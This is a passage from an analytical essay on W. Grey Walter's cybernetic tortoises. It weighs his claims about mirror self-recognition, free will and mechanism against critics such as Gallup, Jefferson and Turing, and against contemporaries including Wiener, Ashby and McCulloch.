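Walter's claims about the dance varied over the years. In 1950 he wrote that a biologist who saw an animal behave like this could fairly credit it with "a capacity for self-recognition". In a passage from *The Living Brain* reproduced in *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, the machine jigs "like a clumsy Narcissus", and the same behaviour in an animal might be accepted as evidence of "some degree of self-awareness". Whoever wrote the exhibition text, in 1953 or later, went further and called the dance formally "diagnostic of self-recognition", on the grounds that it appeared always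 and only in this situation. Walter himself used the words "always and only" in a 1954 talk. By 1963 he was again writing about what he would have concluded if he had thought the machine was alive and had not known how it worked.

The exhibition text also contains the most interesting idea, a hypothesis that recognising oneself may depend on perceiving one's effect on the environment. This is plausible, since if a light goes out every time I respond to it, the light probably has something to do with me. But the tortoise cannot draw this conclusion. Only the people watching can see that the state of the lamp and the signal from the eye go together, because no part of the tortoise's circuit compares them.

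The dance is also less specific than "always and only" suggests. Walter himself said that a white surface could replace the mirror. A person with a torch could presumably produce the same flicker by switching it off whenever the tortoise stopped scanning. The tortoise would then be "recognising itself" in that person's torch.

It is also uncertain how well the machines performed the dance. In the surviving photograph of Elsie at a mirror, the brightest light is the candle on her back, which could not have produced the loop because it stayed lit whatever she did. Holland thinks she was probably approaching the candle's reflection, bumping into the glass and approaching again. The track is a regular zigzag, unlike the tangled path in the drawing that accompanied the 1950 article. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* supports his reading, because parts of the track look flattened, as if by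 collisions. It also identifies the tortoise in the drawing as Elmer. Yet Walter showed a diagram of this photograph in his 1954 talk and pointed to the zigzag as the characteristic sign of a machine reacting to itself.

The replicas have not helped his case. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* describes a 2009 visit to the Bristol robotics laboratory, where the team said they could not satisfactorily reproduce the behaviour Walter had described. This is one second-hand remark with no details of what the team tried, but the circuit gives some reason to expect difficulty. The headlamp is on only while the eye is turning, so the eye should move a little further from the reflection during each flash, and the flicker should soon stop until the next sweep. Something surprising probably did happen in Walter's hall, since he had not planned the effect. He could have checked the cause by covering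 the headlamp and running the tortoise at the mirror again.

The psychologist Gordon Gallup (1970), in *Chimpanzees*, devised a test with a control of this kind. His chimpanzees at first treated their reflections as other animals, but after a few days they began using the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see. He then anaesthetised them and put red dye on one eyebrow and the opposite ear. The dye had no smell and did not irritate the skin, so an animal could find it only by looking. The chimpanzees touched the marks more often with a mirror than without one, but Gallup did not find this response in monkeys.

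Critics have questioned whether the touching shows self-recognition, but a chimpanzee that passes the test has at least used the mirror to learn about its own body and acted on what it learned. The tortoise could not do this, and red paint on Elsie's shell would have made no difference to her dance. The tortoise also had no way to tell its reflection from another tortoise, and it responded to another tortoise's headlamp with a similar oscillation. This undermines Walter's boast in *The Living Brain* that the machine was superior to many "high" animals, which usually take their reflection for another animal.

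### The demand for a better definition

Walter's general reply to such objections was to ask for a definition. He argued that anyone who thinks free will is more than the process in the tortoise must define it as something other than the ability to choose between equal alternatives. He also wanted critics who think self-identification is more than a reflex acting through the environment to say what else it includes, and he did not think Descartes's "cogito, ergo sum" ("I think, therefore I am") was enough.

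This demand is fair, since a critic who says only that the tortoise's choice isn't *real* choice has offered nothing to test. But several critics met it. Taylor asked for beliefs and desires, Jonas for needs, and Gallup's test requires an animal to use its reflection as information about itself. The tortoise meets none of these conditions, and at least the last is easy to check.

Walter, in turn, owed his critics a reason to think that his definitions captured what people meant by the words. He saw the machine dance in front of the mirror before he decided that this was self-recognition, so it is hardly surprising that the machine met the standard. If a definition of free will also applies to a roulette wheel or a coin, then by his own account of what models are for, it has failed and needs replacing.

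Popular accounts tend to leave out the definitions. Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* reports Walter's suggestion that the tortoises "even had free will", without explaining that he meant unpredictability or a choice between equal lights. It quotes his cautious sentence about what the mirror dance would suggest in an animal, but it doesn't mention the headlamp that caused the flickering or the doubts about the photograph.

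## What did Walter think a mind is, and how did he differ from other cyberneticians?

Walter treated his materialism as a rule for doing physiology. In the 1963 essay he wrote that his "professional working hypothesis" was that physiological mechanism can describe all behaviour, "including the highest human functions". This committed him to looking for a mechanism behind a decision or a poem, but not to the view that only matter exists. The hypothesis also covers only behaviour, so someone could accept it and still wonder why pain feels like anything.

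He added what he considered a basic axiom of cybernetics, that "any function or effect that can be defined can be imitated". His example was translation. If translating meant replacing each English word with one Russian word, a computer loaded with a dictionary could do it. But many words have several meanings, some have no equivalent, and the right choice depends on the surrounding sentences. The definition is wrong, as anyone trying to build a machine from it would soon discover. Walter thought much of the axiom's power came from making people work out what they meant.

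Taken literally, the axiom is false. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no step-by-step procedure can decide, for every mathematical assertion, whether it is provable. In *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*, Husbands and Holland (2012) count this result among the foundations of computing. Deciding provability is therefore a function that we can define in a sentence but no machine can perform. Walter could have limited the axiom to functions that someone has specified step by step, but then it would mean little more than that machines can follow complete instructions. The exception doesn't undermine his materialism, because there is no good reason to think that a brain can perform this function either.

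### From imitation to explanation

Imitating a function doesn't explain how a brain performs it. A child and a pocket calculator can both work out that 7 × 8 is 56, but the child probably remembers it from a table, while the calculator uses binary arithmetic. Taking the calculator apart wouldn't show us how the child got the answer. Walter knew this problem from his two-cell creature, in which different internal arrangements could produce the same behaviour.

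Walter wanted his models, or "crystallised hypotheses", to be "pure, transparent and brittle", and so simple that a scientist could look through them at the problem. Such a model begins to explain something when its parts predict facts about the animal that its builder did not set out to copy. Walter proposed to use CORA, his learning circuit, in this way. Its principles were exploration, selection, storage and comparison, and he suggested experiments to measure each stage in human learners.

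Walter found that when a stimulus is repeated, the widespread response it produces in the brain shrinks, and after perhaps fifty repetitions instruments cannot detect it. Any change in the stimulus brings the response back immediately, even a change from a loud sound to a very quiet one. Walter concluded that the response measures how unexpected an event is, and wrote that the cybernetic model had predicted this. He did not say when or how the model made this prediction, so it is hard to judge how much credit it deserves. Still, the finding is the right kind of test for a model, because one that responded only to loudness would fail it.

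### Jefferson's objection

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued against inferring a mind from imitation in June 1949, a few months before the tortoises became famous. His lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons, *The Mind of Mechanical Man*, was mainly about electronic computers. An introduction to *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a broadcast discussion in which he and Turing took part, quotes his remark that we may "despair of language" when we hear that wireless valves think. He also mentioned the tortoise that Walter was proposing to build. He granted that it might look lifelike, but expected a real tortoise to find it a disappointing mate.

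Jefferson would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it (quoted in Artefacts of Writing, 2023). He accepted that a machine could easily signal pleasure or grief, but denied that any mechanism could feel them.

Walter often asked his critics for a definition, but that does little to answer Jefferson's objection. If we define grief by what it makes an animal do, a machine can presumably do the same, but Jefferson's complaint is that this definition leaves out the feeling of grief. In its "neurosis", for example, CORA circled in the dark for five minutes, and we can explain every turn without supposing that it was distressed.

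The word "because" is a problem for Jefferson's own demand. If grief causes a poet to write, then it is one of the causes of behaviour, and a physiologist who traced all of them should find it, or whatever in the brain amounts to it. If grief makes no difference to the writing, nobody could tell from a sonnet whether the poet felt any. Turing made a similar point in 1950 when he argued that, by Jefferson's standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. García (2024) thinks that many of the arguments in Turing's paper make sense as a response to Jefferson.

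So Jefferson asserted that no mechanism can feel, but did not show it. He was right that good imitation is not enough to show feeling, and nothing Walter built gave anyone reason to think it felt anything. Even if Walter's hypothesis were true of every movement a person makes, it would not settle whether a mechanism can feel.

### Telepathy and the television picture

Walter was a materialist, but he gave telepathy some consideration. In *The Living Brain*, Walter (1953) discussed hypnotism, second sight and telepathy, and asked "Is the brain a transmitter?" The last chapter includes "A case for mentality", so he evidently did not want to exclude the mind from science.

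Pickering (2008), in *Brains, Selves and Spirituality in the History of Cybernetics*, was at first unsure what to make of the many visions and yogis in Walter's otherwise down-to-earth book on the brain. He concluded that Walter accepted the yogis' strange powers and wanted a natural explanation for them. Walter thought a yogi who suspends his breath or heartbeat has learned conscious control over normally automatic functions. He described nirvana as the absence of thought in perfect homeostasis, the body's regulation of its own internal state.

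A natural explanation of telepathy would need a physical signal, and radio is a poor candidate. The alpha rhythm, a prominent brain wave, runs at about 10 cycles per second. A radio wave of that frequency would be 30,000 km long, and something the size of a head would radiate almost nothing at that wavelength. A materialist can investigate telepathy without contradiction, but has reason to expect a negative result.

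In his Eddington Memorial Lecture in the late 1960s, Walter described an experiment in which a person's brain activity made a picture appear on a television screen. According to Inglis (1984), electrodes on the scalp picked up electrical surges from the brain, and these triggered the picture. The person did not have to move but had to want the picture to appear. In *Narrow minded*, a review of a book called *The Mind*, Inglis complained that the book's author had ignored this experiment, which Inglis thought bore on what "mind" means.

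Electrodes on the scalp pick up a change in voltage that accompanies the wish to see the picture, and the equipment responds to that voltage as it would to a finger on a switch. This fits Walter's hypothesis, since the wish comes with a measurable physical change. It doesn't refute a dualist, who can reply that the mind wanted the picture first and the brain followed. To settle that, we would need to know what produced the voltage, which the experiment doesn't test.

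### An organ for acting

*Cyborg Spirituality* (Pickering, 2011) connects the yogis with the robots through a theory of what brains are for. In Pickering's reading, the British cyberneticians saw the brain as "performative", meaning that its main job is to act and to adapt to a world that can always surprise it. He quotes the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, the other leading British cybernetician of Walter's generation, who said in 1948 that the brain "is not a thinking machine, it is an acting machine". If most of this activity is unconscious, introspection cannot reveal what a brain can do, and trances and madness become useful evidence.

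Walter contributed his own technique, flashing a strobe light at people who had their eyes closed. In 1945 he and his colleagues found that these people saw moving coloured patterns, and sometimes whole scenes, when the light flashed at close to the alpha frequency. The lamp only went on and off, so the brain must have supplied the movement.

The tortoise fits Pickering's reading well, because it gets around a room without a map or description of it. Much of Walter's other work fits less well. CORA stored the fact that a whistle went with a light. A brain that responds less to the fiftieth click than to the first must also retain something about the earlier clicks, or it could not register that the next one was different.

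Walter also treated the brain as a distributor of information when he guessed at the purpose of the alpha rhythms. He compared the rhythms to traffic lights that change in a regular wave when the roads are quiet. Arriving vehicles trigger the lights and break up the wave, much as the alpha rhythms disappear when a person pays attention. The brain's equivalent of the lights would sort signals into packets and keep the packets from colliding. Walter admitted that any commonplace analogy was probably far too simple.

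Pickering claims that the cyberneticians "wanted to put cognition in its place", not that they denied it. In a talk in *Pickering's Cybernetics*, Pickering (2025) also conceded that no cybernetician's writings contain his story explicitly, and that he had made up his own account of what they had in common. His account works better as an interpretation of the tortoises than as a statement of what Walter believed about human brains.

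### Wiener and the moth

Walter's first meeting with Norbert Wiener went badly. It took place in 1946 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where engineers were installing a machine Walter had designed to break brain waves down into their component frequencies. In recollections reprinted in *W. Grey Walter and Norbert Wiener*, Walter says he was "quite put out" to hear Wiener explain the theory of such analysis as if it were new, while Walter's machine was next door producing a spectrum every ten seconds. Nobody had told Wiener about the machine, and he fell asleep when Walter described it.

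In June 1947, after Wiener visited Bristol, Walter wrote to the physiologist Edgar Adrian that he found Wiener's views hard to absorb. He said Wiener's group was thinking along the lines of the late Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, "but with much less sparkle and humour". Wiener was friendlier in his own letter after the visit, telling Walter that he "got a great deal out of our trip". Boden, who quotes the remark, adds that he may just have been polite.

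Walter and Wiener later became friends and stayed at each other's homes. Walter recorded Wiener's brain waves and found that Wiener was deeply asleep during his naps but woke at once if someone murmured his name or asked him to differentiate 3x². Walter called him one of the greatest men he had ever met. He wrote this after Wiener's death, for a meeting in his honour, so the praise may have been generous. But he had also criticised Wiener in print, in 1969, over their robots.

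Wiener's "moth" was a small light-seeking cart from the late 1940s. It steered by comparing the light on two fixed cells, one on each side, whereas Walter's tortoise scanned with one moving eye. Walter wrote that the moth "would trundle confidently midway between two targets, missing both".

A calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose two equal lamps are 4 metres apart and the cart is 10 cm to the left of the line midway between them. When it is 10 metres short of the lamps, the squares of its distances from them are 1.9² + 10² = 103.61 and 2.1² + 10² = 104.41, so it receives only 0.8% more light from the nearer lamp. At 2 metres the difference is 10.5%. The pull towards one side stays weak until the cart has almost arrived, when it may be too late to turn. A real cart with slightly mismatched cells might veer off anyway, and Walter did not report a trial.

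His larger complaint was that Wiener had discussed the differences between the two machines in two books without seeing their implications for free will. Scanning turns positions in space into a sequence in time, and Walter thought this might resolve the dilemma between determinism and free will. He found the oversight remarkable because Wiener had seen that attaching a time to each statement could remove certain logical paradoxes. For example, Bertrand Russell's set of all sets that do not contain themselves would belong to itself at one moment and not at the next. Wiener did overlook a neat piece of engineering, but scanning only breaks a tie between the lamps and probably does not solve the problem of free will.

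Walter and Wiener differed more in method than in doctrine. Walter described Wiener as "mechanistic, although not merely materialistic", which would also fit Walter himself, but thought him "deaf to practical observations" in some of his theorising. For example, Wiener had approached the alpha rhythms through theory, and Walter replied that the facts were more confusing than Wiener indicated. Many normal people show no alpha rhythm, and others have three or four linked rhythms that sweep across the brain.

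### Craik, Ashby, McCulloch and Turing

In Britain, these arguments took place at the Ratio Club, which the neurologist John Bates founded in 1949 for people who "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". The club eventually had 21 members, and at meetings they ate a simple meal and then turned their chairs towards a blackboard. Professors could not join because the founders wanted open speculation. Walter and Ashby were members from the start, and Turing joined soon afterwards. The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch gave the first talk, in September according to Husbands and Holland, though Boden says December.

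Bates and his friends had thought of calling it the Craik Club. Craik had died at 31, on the last day of the war in Europe. During the war he had visited Walter's laboratory while working on scanning and gun aiming, and had suggested that the brain's rhythms might be a scanning process. Boden traces the tortoise's rotating eye to this conversation, which also helped inspire Walter's models of goal-seeking. But the tortoise does not use Craik's best-known idea, proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. An animal with such a model would expect the stool before reaching it, whereas the basic tortoise has to hit the stool every time.

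Ashby's homeostat, built in 1948, could change its own connections, which the tortoise could not. When a disturbance pushed one of its four linked units outside its limits, a switch in that unit changed the unit's connections at random until the whole system settled down. Each switch had 25 positions, which gave 25⁴ = 390,625 possible arrangements. Walter nicknamed the homeostat *Machina sopora*, the sleepy machine, because it only restored its balance and then did nothing until the next disturbance, like a cat by the fire.

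The joke is fair, since the tortoise explores without provocation. But Ashby's machine was arguably the better test of Walter's own interconnection hypothesis, because it could search among different wirings, while the tortoise's wiring stayed almost the same throughout. The two men evidently took each other's work seriously. Ashby thanked Walter for "much helpful criticism" in the preface to *Design for a Brain*.

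McCulloch approached the brain through logic. In 1943 he and the mathematician Walter Pitts described networks of idealised nerve cells that either fire or stay silent. A cell that needs two active inputs to fire computes "A and B", and a cell that needs only one computes "A or B". McCulloch later said they had been "treating the brain as a Turing machine". Walter also stressed that nerve cells fire fully or not at all, and wrote that the language of nerves has only one word, "yes". But he thought learning was statistical and that logic was a special case of it, so he would not have started from logic as McCulloch did.

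McCulloch was also bolder about the mind. At a London symposium in September 1949, Frederick Golla, the director of Walter's own institute, objected that living beings could "objectify themselves" and that no mechanical thing ever could. McCulloch replied that machines already had ideas and purposes, and that it would not be hard to design one with reflective knowledge of its own thinking, but he offered no design. When Walter made similar claims about self-recognition, he had a machine for people to examine, although his claims held up poorly when they did.

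In Turing's test for machine intelligence, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person, and tries to tell which is which. The machine needs no body, and any mechanism that produces the right answers will do. The tortoise would fail immediately. Walter wanted to begin with an animal that moved about, and wanted scientists to see how every part of the model worked. The Science Museum reports that Walter called the complexity of the brain "not so great" and says that Turing would have disagreed. That may be so, but Walter also wrote of the enormous number of ways in which brain cells can interact, so one remark is a weak guide to his view.

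### Who controls whom

Wiener had helped develop automatic weapons control during the war and, in Walter's words, was "powerfully repelled by the military applications of his skill". In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he hoped that people might still find willing slaves in machines and enjoy the leisure. Walter, writing when nuclear planners treated a hundred million deaths as a calculated risk, called this "a very faint hope indeed". But he was less troubled than Wiener by military uses of his own inventions, and Boden records him pointing out that the tortoises could be adapted to make a better "self-directing missile".

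Walter also warned that a scientist's sketch could easily grow into the legend of a super-robot, partly because cyberneticists used "model" for a theory as well as for a piece of hardware. He advised readers to check in which sense a paper used the word. His own tortoise had been in the newspapers in 1948, before it was built.

Walter expected the next generation of professional cyberneticists to bring more powerful ideas and devices to a technocratic society, and he expected a struggle over "who is to control whom and with what purpose?" He treated governments as feedback systems. A dictator without elections needs spies to find out what people think, and the regime can remain stable as long as the spies only listen. If they begin arresting people for their opinions, they destroy the dictator's source of information, and Walter thought an explosion would follow. He compared this with the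 brain, where an unexpected stimulus engages at most 1% of the available nerve cells, but this small response is an early sign of what the animal will do next. He thought small minorities would likewise give the first sign of political change, so a government ought to listen to them.

He also wrote that "we find no boss in the brain", and that if we must compare the brain to a political system, it resembles an anarcho-syndicalist community, in which workers run their own industries and cooperate without a state. The essay appeared in the March 1963 issue of *Anarchy*, so the audience may have encouraged him. But Boden says that he had moved from communism towards anarchism, so he probably meant it. He also admired Western democracy as a control system, especially the timing of American elections, which he thought damped violent swings of policy.

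The comparison is more useful for describing brains than for recommending a society. People have separate interests to fight over, but brain cells don't, because they live and die with one body. Walter praised the brain for its "freedom without interference", yet the Science Museum quotes the historian Rhodri Hayward calling him a champion of leucotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the frontal lobes. The absence of a boss also leaves his question about purpose unanswered. In his traffic example, the vehicles and the lights can control one another without anyone in charge, but somebody first had to decide that the lights should give every vehicle an equal chance of arriving on time.
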